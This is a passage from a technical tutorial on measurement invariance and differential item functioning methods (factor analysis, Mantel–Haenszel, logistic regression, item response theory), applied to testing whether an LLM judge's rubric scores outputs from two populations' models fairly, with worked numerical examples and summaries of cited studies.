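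Metric invariance is useful even without scalar invariance. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, a recent study of Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, used scales that passed the test of equal loadings but failed the test of equal intercepts. The study therefore treats correlations as comparable but advises caution about comparing averages.

### Working through the intercept example

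In the main example, all the loadings are equal but two intercepts differ. If A's and B's models are equally good, with an average quality of 0, A's models score 3.5 and B's score (4 × 3.5 + 2 × 2.9)/6 = 3.3. If B's models are 0.2 units better, their average score rises by 0.16 points to 3.46, which is still below A's. They would have to be 0.25 units better to score the same as A's.

The analyst sees only the scores, but these contain a clue. Cheung shows that if loadings and intercepts are equal, every item gives the same estimate of the difference in quality once the analyst divides the gap in scores by the loading. When B's models are really 0.2 units better, the example gives:

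| Items | B's average minus A's | Difference in quality this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.44 | −0.55 |
| All six together | −0.04 | −0.05 |

B's models score higher on four items and much lower on two. The scalar model allows only one difference in quality, so it fits badly. An analyst who ignored the poor fit would estimate that difference at about −0.05, which is just as misleading as the raw averages.

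We can't tell from the contradiction which items are biased. The same scores could occur if items 5 and 6 were fair and the judge were too generous to B's models on the other four. Those four could all share a bias, so being the majority doesn't make them trustworthy. The next section covers choosing trustworthy items, called anchors.

The test can detect a bias that differs between items, but it can completely miss one that affects them all equally. If the judge took 0.2 points off B's outputs on all six items, every item would imply that B's models were 0.25 units worse. The scalar model would fit perfectly, and the whole deduction would appear as a difference in quality. A good fit therefore does not prove that the judge is fair. To detect this bias, a researcher needs people from both populations to rate the same outputs, as in the crossed design.

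### Deciding whether a model still fits

The traditional way to compare two models is with the chi-square statistic, χ², which measures how far a model's predictions are from the data. The more restricted model always has the higher χ². If its extra restrictions are correct, the average increase equals the number of degrees of freedom gained. With five degrees of freedom gained, an increase above 11.1 would occur by chance 5% of the time.

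If the example's 800 outputs were independent, moving from the metric to the scalar model would raise χ² by roughly 100. If clustering reduces each population's 400 outputs to the equivalent of 83 independent ones, as calculated for the study design, the expected increase is about 25, and the test would still detect the bias about 95% of the time.

The chi-square test has a well-known weakness. In a large enough sample it rejects models for tiny differences, and in a small one it can miss serious differences. Leitgöb and colleagues therefore also describe a criterion based on the comparative fit index (CFI):

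CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ² and df are the model's chi-square statistic and degrees of freedom, and χ²₀ and df₀ are those of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit. Analysts commonly accept invariance if adding the restrictions lowers the CFI by no more than about 0.01. Another index, the RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation), measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* allows the RMSEA to rise by up to 0.015, and acknowledges that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs.

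In the example, all these criteria agree that scalar invariance fails. The approximate expected values are:

| Model | χ² (independent outputs) | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 18 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Metric | 23 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Scalar | 125 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

The chi-square test and the change in CFI can disagree when the bias is smaller. If items 5 and 6 were each 0.2 points too low for B instead of 0.6, the CFI would fall by just under 0.01 and the judge would pass the CFI test. The chi-square test would usually fail the judge with 400 independent outputs per population, but seldom with 83. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy found that a much stricter limit on the change in CFI, 0.002, seemed to perform well in their simulations. In the example, that limit would fail the judge for a bias of about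 0.09 points on the two items.

The criteria can also disagree on real data. In *Does strict invariance matter?*, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) compared men's and women's answers to seven questions about whether crying is helpful, using data from 210 students. When they added the restrictions for scalar invariance, the chi-square test rejected them (p = 0.002), but the CFI stayed at 0.99 and the RMSEA at 0.09. A researcher using only those two indices would have accepted scalar invariance. Tse and colleagues followed the chi-square test and traced the problem to one item.

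Researchers therefore have some freedom to choose a criterion that gives the answer they want. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) found that published tests reporting indices such as the CFI reached higher levels of invariance. This suggests that these indices are more lenient in practice, though it doesn't prove that anybody chose one for that reason.

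A deeper objection is that no single cut-off suits every study. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* explains that changes in fit indices depend on the model and the data. In the example, a bias of 0.2 points on items 5 and 6 lowers the CFI by just under 0.01 when all loadings are 0.8. If all loadings were 0.4 and the item scores varied as much as before, the same 0.2-point bias would be only twice as large in units of quality, but it would lower the CFI by about 0.08.

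The paper proposes simulating data with the characteristics of the study at hand and deriving cut-offs from the results. McNeish and Wolf (2024), in *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models*, raise a similar objection to the usual standards for a single model's fit, which are a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. The crying questionnaire met the CFI standard but not the RMSEA standard.

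Simulated cut-offs are better than fixed ones, but a developer also needs to know how large the bias is in points. A deduction of 0.2 on two items lowers B's average by 0.07, which hardly matters if the models being compared are half a point apart but matters a great deal if the gap is 0.05.

Despite these disputes, the tests can detect large differences in what a questionnaire measures. In one of the five experiments in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024), some participants answered questions about the meaning of life and others about the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense concept. Invariance failed severely when the analysis treated the two sets of answers as the same measurement. It also failed when some participants had watched a video explaining the rules of a reasoning test, which raised their scores above what their general intelligence would predict. These differences were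 extreme, so the experiments are weaker evidence that the tests can detect the subtle differences there might be in what an LLM judge measures.

### Scores from 1 to 5

The model so far treats scores as continuous, but the judge can only give whole numbers from 1 to 5. Models for ordered categories assume that a continuous response lies behind each score, and that four thresholds divide this response into five ranges. The judge gives a 1 if the response is below the first threshold, a 2 if it is between the first and second, and so on up to a 5 above the fourth. The thresholds replace the intercepts, so scalar invariance requires equal loadings and equal thresholds. If the judge requires more respect from B's models to give a 5 instead of a 4, only the fourth threshold differs, and an intercept would describe this difference poorly.

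The usual estimator for such models is WLSMV, a form of weighted least squares with a corrected chi-square statistic. Maximum likelihood for continuous scores can work as well or better when scores are spread symmetrically around the middle of the scale. It is riskier when most scores are 4s and 5s, which is likely for qualities such as respect because modern chatbots rarely insult their users. Either estimator needs to allow for the clustering of outputs within language models.

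Ordered categories also make it harder to compare raw averages. Tse and colleagues show that this comparison requires strict invariance, which means equal error variances as well as equal loadings and thresholds. Suppose the judge's continuous response to outputs of equal quality averages 0 for both groups, and the thresholds are −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5 for both. The responses have a standard deviation of 1 for A's outputs and 1.5 for B's, perhaps because B's style is harder for the judge to assess.

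| Score | A's outputs | B's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 16% |
| 2 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 15% | 12% |
| 4 | 38% | 26% |
| 5 | 31% | 37% |
| Average score | 3.77 | 3.59 |

B's outputs get more 5s, but they also get more than twice as many 1s, and their average is 0.19 points lower. Extra noise alone shifts the average here about as much as the two biased intercepts do in the main example. If the thresholds were symmetrical around 0, the effects of the extra 1s and 5s on the average would cancel out.

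In Tse and colleagues' simulations, noise of this kind raised the chance of finding a difference in raw averages between groups that were really equal from the intended 5% to as much as 19.5%. Comparing the average quality estimated by the factor model avoided the problem for items with five or seven categories, even when error variances differed. For yes-or-no items, the comparison was valid only if the model held error variances equal wherever they really were equal. This matters for LLM judges because many of them only mark each rubric item as satisfied or not.

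With ordered categories, the way an analyst fixes the scale of the configural model can also change the conclusion of later tests. Wu and Estabrook (2016) show this in *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance* and describe a method that avoids the problem. The statistics package lavaan adopted that method in version 0.6-20. In a forum thread started by Andrija (2026), *Measurement invariance in lavaan*, the package's author, Yves Rosseel, suggested this change as a possible reason why a user's results differed from those of another program. A report of an invariance test should therefore name the software version and the method of fixing the scale.

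The second problem is empty categories, which prevented some models in Tse and colleagues' simulations from producing an estimate. If the judge never gives any of B's outputs a 1, the analyst can combine 1s and 2s for both groups.

### Authoritarianism among Black and White Americans

Research on political attitudes provides a real example of comparable loadings with different thresholds. American surveys often measure authoritarianism by asking which of two traits is more important in a child, such as independence or respect for elders. Black Americans score higher on this scale than White Americans but tend to hold more egalitarian views on policy. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) used multi-group factor analysis on four national surveys from 2008 and 2016 to test whether the questions work differently for the two groups.

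Making the loadings equal across groups did not significantly worsen the fit in any survey (p between 0.096 and 0.714), but making the thresholds equal significantly worsened it in all four (p of 0.001 or less). In three surveys, Black respondents generally chose the "authoritarian" answer at a lower level of underlying authoritarianism than White respondents. One explanation is that valuing respect for elders may express a norm about relations between generations rather than a belief in hierarchy. An LLM judge could similarly misread advice to consult one's parents as disrespect for the user's own choice.

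After Zheng allowed the thresholds to differ, the racial gap changed in size but did not disappear, which suggests that it was partly impact and partly bias. But in the fourth survey, from 2008, Black respondents needed more authoritarianism than White respondents to choose the same answer on three of the four questions. The direction of a bias can evidently depend on the survey, so a developer shouldn't assume that a judge will have the same bias on different sets of prompts.

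The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because it depends on the anchor items that put both groups on one scale. Zheng chose questions on other subjects, including optimism and feelings towards ethnic groups. In three of the four surveys, these anchors failed a test of equal thresholds. Zheng argues that equal loadings are enough for an anchor, but they fix only the unit of the scale. Without equal thresholds or intercepts on at least one item, the scale's zero point can differ between groups, so a difference in averages could still be bias.

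The finding about loadings also needs some caution. Each child-rearing question has only two possible answers, and Tse and colleagues point out that for such questions the metric model is equivalent to the configural one. Testing the loadings separately therefore requires an assumption about the error variances. The configural model also had a χ² of about 2,850 in one survey and 3,000 in another, with 40 degrees of freedom. Large samples raise χ², but values this high may also mean that the child-rearing questions and the anchors don't measure a single attitude. If so, the analysis fails at the first step in those surveys.

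### Factor loadings in humans and language models

Researchers have also used factor analysis to compare people with language models, though the models were answering questions rather than judging. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In human answers to one questionnaire, the items fall into five groups, one for each of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion. None of the models' answers showed this structure, which amounts to a failure of configural invariance.

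The models also tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. The researchers compared items worded in opposite directions after putting them on the same five-point scale. The average difference was close to zero for people, but ranged from 0.6 for GPT-4 to 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A rubric can include a similar check by wording some items negatively. If a judge gives an output high scores for both "respects the user's choice" and "dismisses the user's choice", its scores depend on something other than respect.

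In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues examine one item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that the trait explains 36% of the variation in answers for people and 6% for GPT-4. For GPT-4, the item loaded almost as highly on neuroticism (0.24), so it did not clearly belong to any trait, and the difference between people and GPT-4 is not simply a failure of metric invariance.

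One weakness of the comparison is that all 100 runs came from the same model with the same instructions, so the differences between them were probably mostly random. Factor analysis identifies a trait from how answers vary together, so it can't detect one that hardly varies. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. The low loading could therefore mean that the item works differently for language models, or only that one model's open-mindedness doesn't change between runs. In the 2023 study, the researchers created more variation by telling the models to adopt different personas, and the human factor structure still didn't appear, so the general conclusion is more convincing than the single loading.

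A study of an LLM judge could run into the same problem. If B's 20 models were all about equally respectful, the item scores would correlate weakly with each other even if the judge were perfect, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the items don't measure respectfulness in B.

### Why scalar invariance is not enough to compare single outputs

Scalar invariance allows a researcher to compare the average quality of A's and B's models. Developers also compare individual outputs, for example to choose the best reply or to block replies that score below a cut-off. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that such comparisons require a further condition, called person comparison invariance (the "persons" here are outputs).

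The difference lies in the direction of the inference. Under scalar invariance, outputs of equal quality have equal expected scores. A developer knows the score and wants to infer the quality, so the question is whether outputs with equal scores have equal expected quality. If an output has the observed score C, converted to the scale of quality, its expected quality is

E(ξ | C) = (1 − ω)κ + ωC

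where κ is the average quality in its group and ω is the reliability of the total score, meaning the share of its variance that comes from quality. In the example, the average of the six items has a variance of 0.64 from quality and 0.96/6 = 0.16 from error, so ω is 0.64/0.80 = 0.8.

Suppose the judge is now unbiased on all six items, and the average quality is 0 for A's outputs and 0.5 for B's. One output from each group averages 4.3 points. This is 0.8 points above the intercept of 3.5, so C is 0.8/0.8 = 1.0 for both.

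| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average quality | 0 | 0.5 |
| Observed score, C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calculation | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.0 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 |
| Expected quality | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Both scores are noisy, and a high score is partly luck. Luck probably contributed more to the score of A's output, because A's outputs are usually further below 1.0. Equal scores therefore imply equal expected quality at every score level only if the groups have the same average quality and reliability.

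If the reliabilities differ, the gap changes with the score. With a reliability of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, B's output has the higher expected quality by 0.25 units when C is −1 and by 0.05 when C is 1. The gap is zero when C is 1.5, and above that A's output has the higher expected quality. A developer who blocks low-scoring outputs would therefore treat B's outputs worse than a developer who only selects the highest-scoring ones.

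These gaps are often small. Sočan suggests treating gaps below 0.2 standard deviations as negligible, which would include the 0.1 in the table. In a reanalysis of a ten-item resilience questionnaire, scalar invariance held between people with more and less education, but the groups differed in average resilience and in reliability (0.79 and 0.84). The gap exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only for people who scored 12 or less out of 40.

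The same formula applies to a single model's average score, with the reliability of that average in place of ω. If a fifth of the variation in scores lies between models, an average over 20 prompts has a reliability of 0.83. Two models with equal averages, one from each group, would then differ in expected quality by 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.08 units. With 100 prompts per model, the reliability rises to 0.96 and the difference falls to 0.02. As the study design showed, adding prompts hardly improves the comparison between the two populations' models, but it does make comparisons between individual models fairer.

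A developer could instead use the formula to adjust each score towards its group's average. This would give B's output a higher estimate because B's other outputs are good, which some people would consider unfair even if it is more accurate. It would also be dangerous if the judge were biased. In the main example, the raw scores put B's models 0.25 units too low, so the adjustment would pull their scores towards an average that was also too low.

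## Finding the rubric items that treat groups differently

Multi-group factor analysis can show that a rubric treats A's and B's models unequally, but to repair the rubric, a developer needs to know which items cause the problem. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if outputs of equal quality get different scores on it depending on which population their model was tuned for. Halpin's *Part 2*, from a workshop on these methods, describes an invariance test as testing the hypothesis that no item has DIF, and a DIF analysis as the follow-up when that hypothesis fails. Many DIF analysts skip the invariance test because they only have to decide whether to keep, revise or drop each item.

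DIF is uniform when an item favours one group by the same amount at every level of quality. This corresponds to unequal intercepts, such as the 0.6 points the judge deducts from B's outputs on items 5 and 6 in the example. DIF is non-uniform when the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as quality changes, which corresponds to unequal loadings.

### Comparing pass rates at equal quality

The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts outputs into levels of similar quality and compares the groups within each level. Suppose the judge marks item 6, "avoids moral instruction", only as passed or failed. A researcher takes 300 outputs from each population, 100 at each of three levels of quality. (How to establish the levels is a difficult question, discussed below.)

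| Quality | A's outputs that pass | B's outputs that pass | A's odds | B's odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.25 |
| Medium | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| High | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 2.25 |

The odds are the number of passes divided by the number of failures. They are 2.25 times higher for A at every level, although the gap in pass rates varies between 10 and 20 percentage points. Real data would give a different ratio at each level, so the method combines them:

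odds ratio = Σ(A's passes × B's failures / total) / Σ(A's failures × B's passes / total)

Here the total is the number of outputs at that level, 200. The result is (12.6 + 18 + 9)/(5.6 + 8 + 4) = 2.25.

Testing organisations usually convert the odds ratio to a scale called delta, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed:

delta = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio) = −2.35 × ln(2.25) = −1.91

The minus sign means that the item is harder on B's outputs. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* (Henninger, Debelak and Strobl, 2022) explains how ETS classifies DIF by the size of delta, ignoring its sign. DIF is negligible if the size is no more than 1 or delta does not differ significantly from 0. It is large if the size is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and medium in all other cases. Deltas of 1 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89. Testing bodies still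 use this scheme. For example, *Beyond the Score* describes how ABEM, which certifies emergency doctors in the United States, applies it to exam questions.

The DIF in the example is large by these rules. The standard error of delta is 0.46, and the test of whether delta exceeds 1 gives p = 0.025. But this calculation treats the 600 outputs as independent, although 15 came from each of the 40 tuned models. If outputs from the same model still correlated at 0.2 on this item after matching, the standard error would be about 0.90 and the DIF would count only as medium. As with the agreement tests, the researcher should resample whole models to get a realistic standard error.

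Matching outputs on quality matters because raw pass rates can suggest that an item favours the wrong group. Suppose B's models are better, with 50 outputs of low quality, 100 of medium and 150 of high, while A's have 150, 100 and 50. At the pass rates in the table, 56% of B's outputs and 50% of A's would pass. The item would seem to favour B even though B's outputs pass less often than A's at every quality level.

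### Scores from 1 to 5 and bias that changes with quality

Mantel–Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF completely. If B's outputs passed 50, 60 and 70 times out of 100 instead of 16, 40 and 80, the odds ratio would be exactly 1, even though the judge passed B's worst outputs 20 percentage points too often and its best outputs 20 points too rarely.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds. Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010), in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, review its use and give this version for ordered scores:

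ln[P(X ≤ k) / P(X > k)] = β₀ₖ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃gθ

X is the item score, θ is the matching variable (the measure of quality), and g is 0 for A's outputs and 1 for B's. For scores from 1 to 5, k runs from 1 to 4. The term β₂ measures uniform DIF and β₃ measures non-uniform DIF. If β₃ is zero, a positive β₂ means that B's outputs tend to get lower scores than A's at the same quality. An odds ratio of 2.25 corresponds to a β₂ of ln(2.25), or 0.81. An analyst can test whether both terms are zero and then look at β₂ alone, or test each separately.

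Because significance depends on sample size, many analysts also look at how much the group terms raise R², a measure of how well the regression fits. They disagree widely about what counts as a large increase. Scott and colleagues describe two sets of rules, one in which moderate DIF starts at an increase of 0.13 and one in which it starts at 0.035. In the Mantel–Haenszel example, adding the group raises R² by 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the version of R², so the same bias is large by the ETS rules and negligible by both sets of R² rules. A report should give the odds ratio or the difference in points as well as a label such as "large" or "negligible".

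Item response theory offers a third method. It treats quality as a latent variable, as factor analysis does, instead of relying on an observed total. For a pass-or-fail item, the probability of passing is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is now the latent quality. The difficulty b is the quality at which half the outputs pass, and the discrimination a is how sharply the probability rises with quality, much like a loading. For scores from 1 to 5, the graded response model replaces b with four thresholds. Halpin explains how to test an item with a likelihood ratio:

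1. Fit a model in which every item has the same parameters in both groups, but the mean and variance of quality can differ.
2. Fit it again, letting the parameters of one item differ between the groups.
3. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods and compare it with a chi-square distribution. An item scored from 1 to 5 has five parameters, so a value above 11.1 is significant at the 5% level.
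4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other items.

Halpin applies the test to eight questions about depression, each with four possible answers. Two of them, "go to their room and cry" and "feel restless and walk around", show DIF by gender. At the same level of depression, female respondents had higher expected scores on both.

| Method | When to use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | Pass-or-fail items, especially in smaller samples | Can miss non-uniform DIF |
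| Ordinal logistic regression | Scores from 1 to 5, or when other variables, such as the length of outputs, need adjusting for | Relies on an observed score for matching, and assumes the same group effect at every step of the scale |
| Likelihood-ratio test in item response theory | Scores from 1 to 5 when the sample is large and the model fits | Needs more data and specialised software |

Ordinal logistic regression would be a sensible default for the example study, but it averages differences in the judge's strictness over the whole scale. If the judge is stricter with B's outputs only when deciding between a 4 and a 5, the graded response model can locate that difference.

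Scott and colleagues suggest at least 200 respondents per group for logistic regression, and *Beyond the Score* gives the same minimum for Mantel–Haenszel. The example study has 400 outputs per population, but these count as at least 200 independent outputs only if outputs from the same model correlate at about 0.05 or less on an item after matching.

### A comparison between students and chatbots

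Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tried both Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression on real data. They gave six chatbots two multiple-choice tests that students had taken: a 22-question chemistry test and the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 exam questions, while logistic regression flagged 10 on each test.

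Mantel–Haenszel flagged all 20 of the questions that logistic regression flagged, but the two methods disagreed every time about which group the question favoured. The researchers prefer logistic regression partly because of such disagreements, but the pattern looks more like a reversed label in one analysis than 20 real disagreements. On one chemistry question, 92% of students' answers and 48% of chatbots' answers were correct, although the two groups did about equally well overall. Logistic regression lists this question as harder for chatbots, while Mantel–Haenszel lists it as easier for them.

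Zeinfeld and colleagues' other reason is a placebo test, in which they replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students, 50 times for each test, so that any flag had to be a false alarm. Mantel–Haenszel flagged many questions at least once, which they describe as considerable noise. But by their counts it raised a false alarm in about 3% of cases, fewer than a 5% significance level allows. Logistic regression did better on the exam, with no false alarms, but about equally well on the chemistry test. Most of its false alarms there came from three questions that hardly correlated with the rest.

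The placebo test also misses a more serious risk, which is that a quirk of one chatbot could make a question look biased. The 120 sets of answers came from only six chatbots, so they were far from independent, whereas the randomly chosen students were separate people. In a study of an LLM judge, the researcher could instead split A's 20 models at random into two sets of ten, test for DIF between the sets and repeat this many times. Items that show DIF in much more than 5% of the splits can't be trusted in the comparison between A and B.

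### Why the judge's total is a poor measure of quality

All these methods compare outputs of equal quality, so they need a measure of quality that is fair to both groups. If the judge is biased on some items, that bias would carry into its total or average score over all six, which is the obvious measure to use.

In the example, the judge's bias on items 5 and 6 lowers the average score of B's outputs by 0.2 points. An output from B that has the same average as one from A is therefore really better than it. Matching on the average gives these results:

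| Items | Real bias | Apparent bias after matching on all six items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0.2 points in favour of B |
| 5 and 6 | 0.6 points against B | 0.4 points against B |

The four fair items now look biased, and the two biased items look less biased than they are. Scott and colleagues call the false effect on fair items pseudo-DIF. It is unavoidable here because when outputs have equal totals, those that score lower on some items must score higher on others.

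Purification is meant to solve this problem. The analyst tests every item against the full total, removes the items with DIF from the total and tests again. Iterative purification repeats this until two rounds flag the same items. Removing items 5 and 6 would leave a fair total. In Halpin's depression example, the two questions still showed significant DIF after purification, though their test statistics fell from 31.4 to 26.9 and from 17.2 to 12.6.

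With only six items, purification can easily go wrong. A large sample would make all six apparent biases in the table significant, and removing every flagged item would leave nothing to match on. The analyst should therefore remove the items with the largest apparent bias first. That wouldn't help if the judge were biased by 0.6 points on three items instead of two. Three items would seem to favour B by 0.3 points and the other three would seem to favour A by the same amount, so the analyst could not tell from the scores alone which three were fair.

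Scott et al. and Henninger et al. include the item under test in the total, while Zeinfeld et al. leave it out to avoid contamination. Leaving it out creates a different error when one group is better on average because, as the last section showed, outputs with equal noisy totals then differ in expected quality. If B's models were half a unit better and the judge were fair, matching on the other five items would make each item seem to favour B by about 0.09 points.

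### Anchors and methods that do without them

Item response theory has another form of the same problem, because it relies on anchor items to put A's and B's quality on one scale. Halpin calls the problem circular because the analyst must assume that some items treat the groups the same in order to test which items don't.

A researcher could choose anchors in advance, such as "answers the question" and "facts correct" in the example, by asking people from A and B which items mean the same thing to both groups. This is better than choosing anchors from the scores, but people can be wrong about how a judge applies an item. For example, a judge might mark down B's factual claims because they appear in an unfamiliar style.

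Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, developed a method that needs no anchors. As the last section noted, more than one explanation fits the scores in the example:

| Explanation | Total size of the biases |
|---|---|
| Items 5 and 6 are each 0.6 points too low for B | 1.2 |
| Items 1 to 4 are 0.2 too high and items 5 and 6 are 0.4 too low | 1.6 |
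| Items 1 to 4 are each 0.6 points too high for B | 2.4 |

The method chooses the explanation with the smallest total, which is the true one here. It also provides valid p-values and confidence intervals for each item, which purification doesn't guarantee because it uses the same data to choose the anchors and to test the items. Other methods add a penalty that shrinks small DIF effects to zero, or give little weight to items whose gap between groups differs from the rest.

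Methods of this kind depend on most items being fair, and this isn't always true. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested language models on translated benchmarks and compared each language with English. On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, 48.3% of items showed DIF on average, and 63% did for Swahili and Telugu. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the share ranged from 21% to 69%. The models were answering questions rather than being judged, and a respect rubric might have a smaller share of DIF items. But if A's experts wrote most of the rubric, most of its items could easily suit A.

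### Matching on the wrong quality

A total score can also mislead when it mixes several qualities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores that two LLM judges gave to 81 models on HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Each prompt counted as an item, and a model passed it only if both judges gave a perfect score. The paper compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had a similar overall tendency to refuse.

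Mantel–Haenszel flagged 13 prompts. When the researchers matched models separately on direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one flag remained. Most of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from combining different behaviours in one score. Refusing to reproduce a song, for example, may depend on whether the model has memorised it. A judge's average for "respectful guidance" could cause the same problem if it combined respect with factual accuracy and the two sets of models differed in accuracy.

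Stewart and colleagues warn that narrower matching can also hide real DIF, because a score based on fewer prompts can absorb the differences they were looking for. If a judge disliked the way one developer's models refused all copyright requests, matching on the copyright score would remove the evidence. The study had no human scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the remaining differences come from the models or the judges.

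Matching outputs on human ratings would remove the dependence on the judge. If raters from both populations give each output an overall rating for respectful guidance, the researcher can use these ratings to form the three levels in the Mantel–Haenszel example. The test could then detect even a bias that affected all six items equally, because B's outputs would score lower on every item than A's outputs at the same level. However, ratings from people in A alone could show only whether the judge treats outputs equally when A considers them equally good. Noisy ratings would also cause the same error as matching on an unreliable total, so each output needs several raters.

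### How much of the DIF comes from the judge

Even with good matching, the judge may not be the cause of an odds ratio of 2.25. People scoring the same outputs might also find that B's models moralise more often than A's models of similar overall quality. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) lists DIF analysis among the checks for both human ratings and AI scores. Comparing the DIF results from the two isolates the judge's effect.

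Suppose human raters mark item 6 on the same outputs, and their marks give an odds ratio of 1.2 at the same three levels of quality. The judge's excess is then

2.25 / 1.2 = 1.875

Moving from human to AI scoring therefore raises A's relative odds of passing by 87.5%. On the delta scale, the raters' DIF is −0.43 and the judge's excess is −1.48, just short of the size that ETS calls large. The researcher should calculate the excess separately for each population's raters. If the odds ratio were 1.2 for A's raters and 0.8 for B's, the judge's excess would be 1.875 relative to A's raters and 2.81 relative to B's. "Reading a failed test" discusses what a developer should conclude from such a difference.

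The comparison is more precise when people and the judge score the same outputs. Both will probably fail an output that is unusually preachy for its level, so part of the random error cancels out. Suppose the logarithms of both odds ratios have a standard error of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for the excess would run from about 1.1 to 3.3 if the odds ratios came from different outputs, but from about 1.3 to 2.8 if they came from the same outputs and their errors correlated at 0.5.

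*Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) studied 15,000 American pupils who were learning English. Human raters scored the pupils' spoken answers, and the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to score transcripts of them. They compared native speakers of Spanish with nine other language groups. They matched pupils on reading, writing and listening instead of speaking, because the speaking scores might themselves be biased.

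In grades 9 to 12, the average DIF between language groups was 0.196 standard deviations with human scores. BERT added 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.039), so almost nine-tenths of the DIF in its scores was already present in the human scores. Anyone who had tested only BERT would have blamed the model for that share too. Some of the DIF in the human scores may not be bias, since pupils who read equally well may differ in how well they speak.

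BERT probably added so little because it learned from these raters' own scores. Developers often use LLM judges without training them on local ratings, so the judge's share could be much larger. That share may also vary with the material. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), five of 11 judges changed significantly in severity relative to human raters between two collections of essays.

### Software for the comparison

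The R package aiDIF automates this comparison. Hait (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning for AI-Scored Assessments*, the manual for version 0.3.0, calls the central quantity differential AI scoring bias (DASB). With d for an item's intercept on the log-odds scale, it is

DASB = (d for B, judge − d for B, human) − (d for A, judge − d for A, human)

This is the same comparison as the ratio above. In the example it equals −ln(1.875), or −0.63. If the judge is stricter than people by the same amount for both groups' outputs, the two brackets are equal and DASB is zero.

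The researcher supplies item scores from people and from the judge, and the package fits four sets of item parameters, one for each combination of scorer and group. For paired data, it also resamples the data and refits the parameters, 200 times by default, to estimate how strongly the human and AI results vary together. It subtracts this shared variation from the variance of DASB. Hait notes that treating paired data as independent usually makes p-values too large, so the researcher may miss real bias. The package resamples individual responses, so the researcher would have to adapt the code to resample whole models.

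The four sets of parameters also need a common scale. In Hait's simulations, the AI scores responded only 0.8 times as strongly to ability as human scores did, and the groups differed by half a standard deviation. Without a correction, the test found bias in fair items about 16% of the time instead of 5%. The "linked" option corrects this by estimating the shift that most items share and measuring each item's DASB relative to it.

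The package also labels items by whether they show DIF under human scoring, AI scoring or both. An example in *Introduction to aiDIF* shows that these labels can miss bias that the judge adds. Item 3 of six has DIF under both kinds of scoring, so it is labeled "stable". But its DIF rises from 0.23 under human scoring to 0.55 under AI scoring, and the direct test detects the change (DASB = 0.43, p = 0.002). An item can also be labeled "introduced" when the judge adds no bias, because it crossed the significance threshold by chance.

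Like factor analysis, the linked option cannot detect the bias if a judge marks B's outputs down equally on all six items. The package treats the deduction as a difference between scales, so the researcher still needs the overall comparison from the crossed design.

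## Estimating a judge's severity and its sensitivity to content

An item-by-item test can't detect a judge that marks B's outputs down equally on all six items. The judge's severity differs between the populations, meaning how much quality an output needs to get the next higher score. Exam boards have the same problem with human examiners, and they use rater models to estimate each examiner's severity and whether it varies between groups of candidates. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024) describes how the Duolingo English Test runs this check on its automated scorers by comparing scores across genders and first languages after controlling for the quality of the responses.

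### The many-facet Rasch model

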